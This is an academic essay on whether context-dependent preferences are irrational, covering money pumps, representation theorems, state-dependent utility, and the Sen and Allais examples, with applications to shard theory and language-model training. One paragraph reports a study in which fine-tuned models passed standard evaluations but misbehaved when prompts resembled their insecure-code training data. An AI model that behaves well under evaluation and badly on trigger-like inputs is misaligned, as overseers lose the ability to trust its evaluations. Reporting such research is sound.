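# Whether preferences that depend on context are incoherent: money pumps, representation theorems and the description of outcomes

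## Preferences, expected utility and dependence on context

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. It describes an agent as having a single ranking of everything it might choose, consistent enough to be represented by numbers. Many agents do not seem to have such a ranking. For example, someone may turn down dessert at every weekday lunch and take it at every party, year after year, without feeling that they have changed. Some accounts of human values, and of the values of trained AI systems, generalise from such cases and hold that an agent has many values and that its situation determines which of them are active.

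One view is that an agent violates expected utility theory if it ranks the same two things in opposite ways in different contexts, and that a trader who notices can take its money. Another view is that dessert at a party and dessert at a weekday lunch are different outcomes. If the occasion counts as part of what the agent chooses, a single consistent ranking may cover every case.

### Outcomes, prospects and preferences

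An outcome is a description of how things turn out. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) requires this description to capture "everything that the agent cares about". Much of the dispute depends on this requirement, because it means that what the agent cares about determines whether the situation belongs in the description. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, a raffle ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a car is a prospect with two possible outcomes. A prospect with only one possible outcome is a sure prospect.

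A preference compares two prospects. X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ∼ Y. These definitions imply that an agent cannot strictly prefer X to Y and Y to X within one ranking, and Gustafsson remarks that it is hard to grasp what a violation would be like. So choosing A over B today and B over A tomorrow needs some other explanation, such as a second ranking, a finer description of what the agent chose between, or a mistake.

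Preferences also differ from choices. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, considered identifying the two but saw a difficulty. Choices happen one after another, so each could come from an orderly momentary ranking, and no series of choices could ever show that someone's ranking of three or more things was disorderly. They found it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that an agent has over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for it. Gustafsson similarly holds that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X higher if one were to compare them. An agent therefore need not store a verdict on every pair.

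A person who eats dessert at parties but not at lunch may have an entirely stable disposition, even though whether she ranks eating dessert above skipping it changes with the setting.

### The four axioms

XpY denotes a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p, where X and Y may themselves be lotteries. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms, stated here in Gustafsson's formulation. Each example violates one of these axioms.

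- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects. For all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. *Example:* somebody finds the Venus de Milo and *Don Giovanni* simply incomparable, a case that Davidson and colleagues raise.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. *Example:* a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefers three lumps to one.
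- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both sides leaves a strict preference as it was. If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. *Example:* somebody prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. *Example:* somebody prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for a chance of the second bar.

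Gustafsson distinguishes incomparability from indifference by the effect of a small change. If an agent is indifferent between two prospects and one becomes slightly worse, the agent will prefer the other. An agent who cannot compare two prospects, such as a statue and an opera, may still be unable to compare them after the statue loses a dollar in value.

Suppose an agent satisfies all four axioms, and consider prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Write X(o) for the probability that prospect X gives to outcome o. Then there is a function u, the agent's utility function, that assigns a number to every outcome so that, for all prospects X and Y,

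X ≿ Y if and only if Σ X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ Y(o) · u(o),

where each sum runs over all outcomes o. Each side is an expected utility, an average of the utilities of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The numbers summarise the ranking, and nobody has to suppose that the agent calculates with them.

The person in the example for independence violates that axiom, so no utility function fits their preferences, at least while the outcomes are only sums of money. If getting nothing has utility 0, preferring a guaranteed million requires u($1M) > ½ · u($3M). Preferring the one-in-three chance of three million requires ⅓ · u($3M) > ⅔ · u($1M). Multiplying both sides by 3/2 gives ½ · u($3M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first requirement.

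### The money pump

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is Davidson and colleagues' story of a corrupt appointment, an idea they owe to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because a difference of $1,000 is enough to outweigh rank. His preferences therefore form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

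In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean takes the bribes and the candidate starts with contract A. The candidate pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, which he prefers, then another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is offering C again. The candidate pays because, on Gustafsson's assumption, anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so would give up some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to have X instead.

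Davidson and colleagues had a further complaint about Mr. S., which involves no bribes. They thought that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other available option. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever job he takes, he would rather have another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the bribes to show a loss, but the modern argument depends on one. A money pump is a known series of offers through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, and the argument is that preferences are irrational if they expose an otherwise rational agent to such a series.

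The agent has to know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to a trader who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent with this knowledge can look ahead and refuse one of the dean's swaps, though Gustafsson constructs other pumps that work against agents that look ahead.

Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. Mr. S. meets this condition because he has all his cyclic preferences at once. An agent whose ranking changes with its situation may not have cyclic preferences in any single situation, so the dean's story is not yet an argument against such an agent.

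### Preferences indexed by context

A context here is the situation in which an agent chooses, including the task, the time of day, who else is present and the wording of the question. An agent has context-indexed preferences if it has a ranking for each context and chooses by the ranking for the context it is in. R(c) denotes the ranking for context c. Each R(c) may satisfy all four axioms on its own. The simplest case has two contexts and two options, with A ≻ B in one context and B ≻ A in the other.

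The family of rankings stays fixed as the agent moves between contexts, so an agent that returns to an earlier context also returns to its earlier ranking. Several other things can make an agent choose A on one occasion and B on another, and they behave differently.

A change in information can change a person's choice without changing her ranking of outcomes. A commuter takes an umbrella when the forecast is for rain and leaves it at home when the forecast is dry. Her ranking of outcomes (dry and unencumbered, dry with an umbrella to carry, wet) is the same all week. In the formula, the probabilities X(o) change and the utilities u(o) do not. If the forecast were the same every day, she would make the same choice every day. A change in information can be hard to tell from a change in ranking, because contexts often carry information. A doctor who prescribes differently in a city hospital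 and a village clinic might have different values in the two places, but more likely has different evidence about the patients.

Random error can also look like a preference that depends on context. Suppose a shopper who wants skimmed milk picks up the wrong carton one time in twenty. These slips are unrelated to the context, and the shopper would put the carton back if they noticed. Someone who watched a single choice in each of two shops could easily mistake a slip for a preference that depends on the shop, but watching fifty choices in each would correct the mistake.

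Some changes of preference are lasting changes of taste. A woman who hated olives at ten and loves them at forty has had two rankings, but the old one does not return when she visits her childhood kitchen. Davidson and colleagues would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices. They also formally represent valuations that change over time by treating a thing at one time and the same thing at a later time as two different alternatives. This is an early instance of redescription, the practice of adding features to the description of an outcome until an apparent violation of an axiom disappears.

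### Why the question comes up for AI

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of what human values are and how they form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. On this account, shards form through reinforcement. When a friend smiles, for example, the person's reward centre activates. The brain then credits the thoughts that led to this reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, and strengthens and generalises them. This creates an influence towards friendship that becomes active in the right kind of situation.

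LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, an entry on a discussion forum where much work on AI alignment appears, applies this mechanism to artificial neural networks as well as brains: when a circuit's activity leads to reinforcement, training makes the circuit more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. If that is right, trained values normally depend on context, in both machines and people. Introducing an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether superhuman AI will look like ruthless, coherent optimisation of a utility function or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

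The behaviour of some current models also depends sharply on context. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can make a language model behave badly well beyond those examples. In the experiments of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), some fine-tuned models looked fine on standard evaluations and misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data. In one case, insecure computer code made up just 5% of the training mix, and the model still misbehaved when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. A model with a separate ranking for code-like situations would act this way, but so might a model that has one ranking and treats the format as information about what kind of answer the situation calls for, and the behaviour alone does not show which of the two it is.

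### Two licences

In an invented example, a software agent holds one of two licences, A or B, and works in either coding or writing sessions. It would pay up to 3 credits to hold A instead of B in coding sessions, and the same amount to hold B instead of A in writing sessions. Credits are worth the same to it in every session, and a seller will charge 1 credit to swap either licence for the other.

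In the session version of the case, a licence is valuable to the agent only for its use in the present session. Suppose the agent starts with B and goes through ten sessions that alternate between coding and writing, starting with coding. If it swaps every time, it pays 10 credits and has the better licence in all ten sessions, which is worth 30 credits, so it comes out 20 ahead. If it keeps B throughout, it pays nothing but has the better licence only in the five writing sessions, which is worth 15. The seller profits from the swaps, and the agent has nothing to regret. Its preferences fit one unchanging ranking, in which coding with A is 3 credits better than coding with B, and writing with B is 3 credits better than writing with A.

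In the year-end version, the licences have no use during the sessions, and all that matters is which one the agent holds at the end of the year. In coding sessions, the agent still values ending the year with A 3 credits more than ending it with B, and in writing sessions the reverse is true. If it considers each offer on its own, it pays 1 credit for A in a coding session and 1 credit for B in the next writing session. It then holds B again but has 2 fewer credits, which is worse by both of its rankings than keeping B and paying nothing.

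The two versions have the same offers and prices but differ in which context matters. The context of choice is the situation the agent is in when it chooses. The context of the outcome is the situation in which it uses or enjoys the thing it chose. The year-end agent's ranking depends on the context of choice, while the outcome (a particular licence on the last day of the year) is the same wherever the agent is when the offer arrives.

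In the session version, the context of choice is always the same as the context of the outcome, so the swaps alone do not show which one the agent responds to. An offer for a later session would show this. Suppose that during a writing session the seller offers a choice of licence A or B for use in tomorrow's coding session. An agent that cares about the context of the outcome buys A. An agent whose ranking follows the context of choice buys B, and tomorrow it will wish it had bought A.

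Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, draw a closely related distinction between context-variance and context-relatedness. In their model, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties and attends to only some of them. Under context-variance, the context changes which properties the agent cares about, as when some settings make a shopper diet-conscious and others do not. Under context-relatedness, the agent cares about the context itself, or about how an option relates to it. Their example is a dinner guest who never takes the largest slice of cake because that would be impolite.

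The year-end agent is a case of context-variance. The guest is more like the agent in the session version, since one stable concern explains every choice. However, the contexts in Dietrich and List's model are always contexts of choice, not later situations of use. Dietrich and List think that context-variance often underlies framing effects and other limits on rationality, and that context-relatedness often underlies sophisticated conduct such as following norms. They deny that context-variance is always a failure of rationality.

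## What the representation theorems require of such preferences

An agent that satisfies the four axioms has a utility function, and results of this kind are called representation theorems. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) give their typical form in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, some utility function and some probability function together yield an expected-utility ranking that matches those preferences. Such a match does not show how the agent works inside. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is a machine.

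The theorems define preferences over different kinds of objects. For context-indexed preferences, the kind of object determines whether the context can be included without difficulty in the outcome, in the state of the world, or in neither.

### Three theorems and their objects

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the earliest of the three theorems in the 1940s. It applies to rankings of prospects, whose probabilities are known. Its modern form combines the result stated above with its converse, so that a ranking has a utility function u if and only if it satisfies the four axioms.

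If the function u represents a ranking of lotteries, so does a · u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. The probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so this change multiplies every expected utility by a and then adds b, which leaves every comparison the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The scale and starting point of a utility function are therefore conventions, as long as there is only one ranking to represent.

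Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome, so a modeller can include the context in the outcome. But the agent must then rank every lottery over these enlarged outcomes, including one that gives "coding with licence A" or "writing with licence A" on the toss of a coin.

The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with the more common case in which nobody hands the agent any probabilities. His theorem of 1954 uses states of the world, outcomes and acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. For the commuter with the umbrella, rain and sunshine are states, and leaving the umbrella at home is the act that gives "wet" in the one and "dry and unencumbered" in the other. From preferences over acts alone, Savage derived both a probability p(s) for each state and a utility function u, such that the agent ranks any act f by

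Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states (with infinitely many states, as in Savage's own version, an integral replaces it).

Savage assumes that the value of an outcome does not vary with the state of the world, so s enters u only through f(s). Two of his axioms, P3 and P4, express this. Under P3, an agent that prefers outcome x to outcome y also prefers receiving x to receiving y in any event it considers possible, other things equal. Under P4, which of two events an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

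He also assumes that every outcome could occur in every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) sets out a version in which the agent ranks all functions from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could carry them out. The commuter therefore has to rank an act that leaves her wet if the sun shines and dry if it rains.

These two assumptions make Savage's framework awkward for the agent with two licences. If the kind of session is the state and the licence is the outcome, the agent violates P3 by preferring A to B when coding and B to A when writing. If the session is instead part of the outcome, the outcomes are "coding with A", "writing with A" and so on. P3 is then no longer a problem, but there must be an act that yields "coding with A" in a writing session. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents whose utilities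 depend on the state, and they think human beings are arguably such agents.

Hill (2010) gave conditions for a representation in Savage's framework that does not require P3 or P4, the axioms that context-dependent preferences can violate. The representation uses a single measure over pairs of a state and an outcome instead of a separate probability and utility.

The third theorem has only one kind of object. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved it in 1966, and it supports the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Preferences in this theory range over propositions, and "the agent holds A", "this is a coding session" and "this is a coding session and the agent holds A" are all propositions. If two propositions α and β cannot both be true, the desirability V of "α or β" is an average weighted by probability:

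V(α or β) = [P(α)V(α) + P(β)V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)].

If holding A has desirability 3 while coding and 0 while writing, and an agent that holds A has a one-in-three chance of coding, then holding A has desirability 1. Context causes no difficulty here because the agent does not have to rank contradictions such as "coding with A in a writing session".

Some philosophers prefer this theory because they think it asks less of an agent than Savage's does. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, disagree. One of the theory's two main axioms, Impartiality, seems to have no justification except that it delivers a probability measure, and they say Bolker and Jeffrey acknowledged this. The theory also requires every proposition other than the contradiction to have a probability above zero. The propositions must form an atomless algebra,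 meaning one can always split a proposition into more specific ones. No proposition is then a complete description of how things turn out, so the theory has nothing that quite corresponds to an outcome.

Bolker's theorem also determines less, since preferences constrain probabilities and desirabilities together without fixing either. Suppose that an agent gives coding and writing a probability of ½ each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Probabilities of ¾ and ¼ with desirabilities of ⅔ and −2 fit the same preferences, provided that one adjusts the numbers for all other propositions by the same rule and that every original desirability was above −2. Mongin and Baccelli mention that this indeterminacy disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound, but they find that condition artificial.

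### One function for every context

Suppose that an agent has a ranking R(c) for each context c, and that each of these rankings satisfies the four axioms. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, each has its own utility function u_c. For each context, pick any positive number a_c and any number b_c, and define

U(x, c) = a_c · u_c(x) + b_c.

Because a_c and b_c are constant within context c, expected values of U order prospects in that context exactly as expected values of u_c do. So a single function, defined on pairs of an outcome and a context, represents all of the agent's rankings.

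This derivation does not limit the number of contexts or how sharply preferences differ between them. It would work just as well for an agent whose values reversed every week, which is one reason for the charge, discussed below, that adding contexts deprives the theory of content.

The function U is also far from unique. Its scale and zero point can be chosen separately for each context, because the agent's choices within contexts don't determine either. This wasn't apparent in the licence example because credits were assumed to be worth the same to the agent in every session. That assumption is itself a preference across contexts, and it fixes the scales.

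Suppose instead that each session issues its own credits, which expire when the session ends. While coding, the agent values A at 3 coding credits more than B, and while writing, it values B at 3 writing credits more than A. Let u_coding be the number of coding credits it has left, plus 3 if it holds A. Let u_writing be the number of writing credits it has left, plus 3 if it holds B. Suppose both functions start with a scale of 1, and we then multiply the scale of u_coding by 10.

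In a coding session, A's advantage over B is now worth 30 units rather than 3, and a coding credit is worth 10 units rather than 1. The agent still pays 2 coding credits to get A instead of B and still refuses to pay 4. It also still prefers an even chance of A to one extra credit for certain, because the chance adds 15 units and the credit adds 10, where before they added 1.5 and 1. Someone who observed its choices within coding sessions and within writing sessions could not detect the change.

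The agent must now choose before it knows whether its next session will be coding (probability ⅓) or writing (probability ⅔). As things stand, it will get the wrong licence either way, B for coding or A for writing. It can switch to the right licence for one kind of session but not both.

| | Coding scale 1 | Coding scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A over B in a coding session | 3 | 30 |
| Most the agent pays for A, in coding credits | 3 | 3 |
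| Value of B over A in a writing session | 3 | 3 |
| Most the agent pays for B, in writing credits | 3 | 3 |
| Expected gain from upgrading coding | ⅓ × 3 = 1 | ⅓ × 30 = 10 |
| Expected gain from upgrading writing | ⅔ × 3 = 2 | ⅔ × 3 = 2 |

The agent upgrades writing when the coding scale is 1 and coding when the scale is 10. It would be indifferent at a scale of 2.

The starting points b_c do not affect this decision, because neither upgrade changes which session comes next, so they add the same amount to both sides. They would matter if the agent could pick its next task, because it would then have to compare, say, coding with B and writing with A.

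A plan assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to every context. Only preferences over plans can fix the scales, and the four axioms, applied to each R(c) separately, do not require the agent to have any. Without such preferences, the agent's ranking of plans is incomplete, and many versions of U fit it equally well. Having them is a further commitment, because the agent's ranking of plans might violate transitivity or independence even though every R(c) satisfies all four axioms.

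### Contexts as states

A plan has the same form as one of Savage's acts, with contexts in the place of states. Economists speak of state-dependent utility when the value of an outcome varies with the state, as the value of a bottle of water does between a cold day and a hot one. David Kreps's textbook of 1988 contains a representation theorem that allows for this. Write π(x|c) for the chance that plan π gives outcome x in context c. A ranking of plans satisfies the four axioms if and only if some function r exists such that the agent ranks plans by

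Σ_c Σ_x π(x|c) · r(x, c).

The value of a plan is thus a sum of contributions, one from each context. Preferences over plans determine r up to a single scale shared by all contexts and a separate zero point for each.

The formula has no separate term for the probability of a context, because r already includes it. If the agent thinks that context c will occur with probability p(c), then r(x, c) is p(c) · a_c · u_c(x), up to a constant. The agent's choices reveal only the product p(c) · a_c, not the individual factors. Baccelli derives the general result in one line, by multiplying and dividing each term by some other probability q(c). The probability becomes q(c), the utility is multiplied by p(c)/q(c), and their product is unchanged.

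The agent with a coding scale of 10 gives coding a weight of ⅓ × 10 = 10/3 in its plans and writing a weight of ⅔ × 1 = ⅔. A second agent expects to be coding with probability 5/6 and has a scale of 4 in both contexts, so its weights are the same: 5/6 × 4 = 10/3 and 1/6 × 4 = ⅔. The two agents therefore make the same choice between any two plans, although the first values a coding credit ten times as much as a writing credit and the second values them equally but expects to be coding most of the time.

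This difficulty arises only when the probabilities are the agent's own. If somebody decides the next session by rolling a die in front of the agent, both sides know the probabilities, and the agent's choices between plans reveal the scales.

P3 and P4 rule out reversals such as the one between coding and writing, but they do not remove the difficulty. A difference only in scale changes no choices, so an agent with such a difference satisfies both axioms. Baccelli illustrates this with two currencies that trade one for one in one state and two for one in the other. An observer who assumes that money has the same value in every state will infer probabilities of ½ and ½ from bets in the first currency, and ⅓ and ⅔ from bets in the second, even though the agent's beliefs are the same in both cases.

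Decision theorists disagree about what would separate the two factors. According to Baccelli, the prevailing view is that choices can separate them only if the agent has influence over which state occurs. Others would ask the agent what it believes. Baccelli argues that the agent does not need this influence, and that the problem is less severe for theories other than expected utility.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the same mathematics to the training of language models. The prompts are the states, the responses are the outcomes, and a language model is a plan, since it assigns a probability distribution over responses to every prompt. The preferences are those of the developer who chooses between models, not those of a model. Savage's assumption would mean that a response is equally good whatever the prompt, which they call "not plausible". They offer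 no experiment to support this remark, but it needs little support, since "Paris" is a good answer to some questions and a useless answer to most.

Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is a version of the open scales. Suppose that two models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers might agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which model is better, because they weigh the prompts differently. Their pairwise comparisons of responses would be identical, so no training method that uses only such comparisons can pick the right model for both developers. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt and the other has slightly better style on two others, so a count of wins favours the second model.

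Training makes trade-offs of this kind even when nobody has supplied the weights. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through one training run with a standard method that learns from pairwise comparisons. The average loss improved, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

They then asked labellers how much they would pay for the better response, and compared training on these amounts with training on plain comparisons. In a small test with models that differed on only three prompts, the method that used payments selected the model the labeller preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for plain comparisons. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same on every prompt, as in the stipulation about credits. The test is some evidence that people can supply a usable exchange rate between contexts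 when asked.

### When the context belongs to the whole prospect

Some uses of several utility functions are incompatible with the four axioms. In *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Honda and Sun (2024, revised March 2026) propose a theory in which the context is a feature of the lottery itself. The agent regards all prizes up to some threshold d as disappointing. A lottery's context is the total probability π that it gives to disappointing prizes, and the agent evaluates the lottery with a utility function u_π for that context. Only the utilities change with the context, and the probabilities enter the calculation in the ordinary way.

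A person might face a 90% chance of $0 and, for the remaining 10%, prefer equal chances of $100 and $200 to $150 for certain. If the 90% chance were of $90 instead, the same person might prefer the $150.

Honda and Sun reproduce this pattern with just two utility functions, u and v. Any prize up to $20 counts as disappointing, and the person uses v if the chance of disappointment exceeds 75% and u otherwise.

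- With $0 as the worst prize, v applies, with v(0) = 0, v(100) = 10, v(150) = 25 and v(200) = 50. The riskier lottery is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 3, and the safer one 0.1 × 25 = 2.5.
- With $90 as the worst prize, u applies, with u(90) = 15, u(100) = 20, u(150) = 50 and u(200) = 60. The riskier lottery is worth 13.5 + 1 + 3 = 17.5, and the safer one 13.5 + 5 = 18.5.

The theory gives up independence but keeps completeness and transitivity. Both pairs of lotteries mix the same two options with a 90% chance of something else, so independence requires the same preference in both. In place of independence, Honda and Sun use an axiom called Contextual Substitutability, under which one can replace each prize in a lottery with a suitable gamble between the best and worst prizes. Which gamble is suitable depends on the lottery's chance of disappointment. Independence therefore still holds among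 lotteries with the same chance of disappointment, and a violation can occur only when mixing changes the context.

The agent with two licences can keep independence because each of its contexts is part of a single outcome. Changing the probabilities in a lottery between "coding with A" and "writing with B" does not change the value of either pair. In Honda and Sun's theory, by contrast, adding a large enough chance of $0 to a lottery can change the values of its other prizes.

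Honda and Sun's utility scales also cannot be chosen separately for each context. They prove that, unless every prize counts as disappointing, two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences only if a single change of scale and starting point converts the whole first set into the second. This is because their agent has a single ranking that compares lotteries across contexts. The best and worst possible prizes have the same utility in every context, which fixes a common scale. The restricted form of independence alone would not fix a common scale, because it places no condition on how values in one context relate to values in another.

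### Representation and exploitation

These three theorems connect axioms about preferences with the existence of certain numbers. None of them involves a trader, a series of offers or a loss. They are not "coherence theorems", although writers on AI safety have often cited them as such. A coherence theorem, in those writers' sense, implies that an agent is liable to end up with something dominated if it does not act as if it maximised expected utility.

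The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, comes closer. It connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility under some probability distribution, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pump arguments are the usual way to show that violating an axiom leads to a loss, and they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. For example, an agent that cannot compare some of its options might refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. A later section examines this policy.

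The inference also fails in the other direction, and this failure matters more for context-indexed preferences. The year-end agent has two rankings, each of which satisfies all four axioms. A single function U(x, c), where c is the context of choice, represents both rankings. The agent chooses the option with the higher U at every offer and still pays 2 credits for nothing.

One objection is that this definition of "coherence theorem" is too narrow. People also use the phrase for any result showing that an agent that avoids certain mistakes has a certain property, and the representation theorems clearly concern a kind of consistency. They establish exactly what an agent gains by satisfying the axioms together, and anyone with independent grounds for the axioms can rely on the theorems for what follows from them. Some who make this objection add that decision theory describes behaviour, and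 that an agent that avoids losses by remembering what it has turned down may look, from the outside, just like an agent with complete preferences.

The objection seems right about usage, but it does not supply the missing argument. Anyone who predicts that capable agents will come to maximise a single utility function still has to defend the axioms and say what the agent's preferences are about, because the theorems take that as given. In the licence case, for example, the same swaps at the same prices waste credits in the year-end version but not in the session version.

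## Counting the context as part of the outcome

The representation theorems use whatever description of outcomes the modeller supplies, so anyone who wants to clear an agent of violating an axiom can try describing the outcomes more finely. The session version of the licence case suggests that the finer description is sometimes right. The method is easiest to see in choices without risk.

### Cake and tea

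The economist Amartya Sen supplied the two standard examples. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) discusses one in which a dinner guest takes a piece of cake before somebody else does. If the plate holds a small piece (x) and a medium piece (y), she takes x. If it also holds a large piece (z), she takes y, because she thinks it rude to take the largest piece. In the other example, an acquaintance invites a woman home. If she can go for tea (x) or not go (y), she goes. If the acquaintance also offers cocaine (z), she does not go.

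Both women violate the contraction condition, which Sen calls property α. If an agent chooses an option from a menu, it must also choose that option from any smaller menu that still contains it. Write C(S) for the set of options that the agent would choose from menu S. Then

if B ⊆ A, y ∈ B and y ∈ C(A), then y ∈ C(B).

Any agent that chooses by a fixed ranking of the options satisfies this condition, because if y is at least as good as everything in {x, y, z}, it is at least as good as everything in {x, y}. The condition is more basic than transitivity, because no fixed ranking, not even a cyclic one, can explain all the choices of an agent that violates it.

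Each woman takes y from {x, y, z} and x from {x, y}. In this notation their choices are identical, although the guest is following a rule and the other woman has learned something about her acquaintance. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) added that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. For example, the guest might be delighted if her host handed her the largest piece.

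The usual way to rescue property α is to add the menu to the description of each option. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) applies this to the cake example. With two pieces on the plate, the guest's options are now "x for her, leaving y" and "y for her, leaving x". With three pieces, they are "x for her, leaving y and z", "y for her, leaving x and z" and "z for her, leaving x and y". No option appears on both menus, so the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one, and the guest satisfies property α whatever she chooses, even if she chooses by tossing a coin.

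A less detailed description does better. Suppose that only a piece's rank by size on the plate counts. The two-piece plate then offers the next-to-largest and the largest piece, and the three-piece plate offers both of these and the smallest. The guest takes the next-to-largest piece each time, so property α applies and she satisfies it. Baccelli and Mongin list this description among those that leave the condition empty, which seems to be a mistake. The description also makes a prediction, which a guest would refute by taking z from a plate with only y and z. But it ignores how large the pieces are, so its prediction would be wrong for a guest who takes the largest piece when the next-to-largest is a crumb.

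It is better to treat the invitation to tea as a choice under uncertainty, as the economist Walter Bossert has done. "Going for tea" can mean tea in a house without cocaine or tea in a house with it. Suppose the woman values tea in a house without cocaine at 1, staying at home at 0, and tea in a house with cocaine at −5. She will go if she thinks the chance of cocaine in the house is below one in six. The offer of cocaine makes her certain that it is there, so she stays at home. Her ranking of outcomes stays the same throughout, as the commuter's did when the forecast changed.

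Baccelli and Mongin object that property α still holds only vacuously, because the option she first accepted, tea in a house that might or might not contain cocaine, is no longer available once she has heard the offer. That is correct, but the explanation still has content, since it implies that she would also stay at home if a neighbour told her about the cocaine and the menu stayed the same.

### The Allais paradox

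A problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 is harder to resolve by redescription. The agent will draw one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls. The prizes are in millions of French francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose p₁ over q₁ and q₂ over p₂. With p₁ the agent is certain of a fortune. The prize in q₂ is five times the prize in p₂, and the chance of getting nothing is only slightly higher (90% rather than 89%).

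No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. Choosing p₁ over q₁ requires

u(100) > 0.89 u(100) + 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Adding 0.89 u(0) to both sides then turns the left side into the expected utility of p₂ and the right side into that of q₂, so p₂ is better than q₂. The reason is that, as the table shows, the two lotteries in each pair pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and the pairs differ only in the amount of that shared payment. Savage's sure-thing principle, his counterpart of independence, is that a payment two acts have in common cannot affect which of them is better.

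The proposal is to redescribe the outcome of drawing ball 11. An agent who draws it after choosing q₁ has given up a certain 100 million, so her outcome is "0 with regret". If she had chosen q₂, she would probably have won nothing anyway, so her outcome is "0 without regret". The two pairs now differ in the middle column as well as the last one, so the sure-thing principle no longer applies.

However, an agent who feels regret on ball 11 should feel it on other balls too. If she chose p₁ or p₂ and draws ball 4, she has missed 500 million. Baccelli and Mongin include regret in every cell where it belongs and then apply minimax regret, a standard rule under which the agent picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Suppose u(0) = 0, u(100) = 10 and u(500) = 15. The greatest regret from p₁ is 15 − 10 = 5, and the greatest regret from q₁ is 10 − 0 = 10, so she chooses p₁. The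 greatest regrets from p₂ and q₂ are also 5 and 10, because balls 12 to 100 cause no regret in either pair, so she chooses p₂ and does not show Allais's pattern.

Disappointment works differently. Regret compares a result with what another lottery would have paid on the same ball, while disappointment compares it with what the same lottery might have paid on other balls. The average payment from q₁ is 139 million and from q₂ 50 million, so drawing ball 11 is a much greater let-down after q₁. Keep the same utilities, and suppose that falling 139 million short of the average costs 50 units while smaller shortfalls cost nothing. Then q₁ is worth 1.5 + 8.9 − 0.5 = 9.9, against 10 for p₁, and q₂ is worth 1.5, against 1.1 for p₂. These are Allais's choices. (Baccelli and Mongin derive them from a rule that looks only at each lottery's worst outcome, but that rule would favour p₂, whose worst outcome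 disappoints less. Averaging gives the result they want.)

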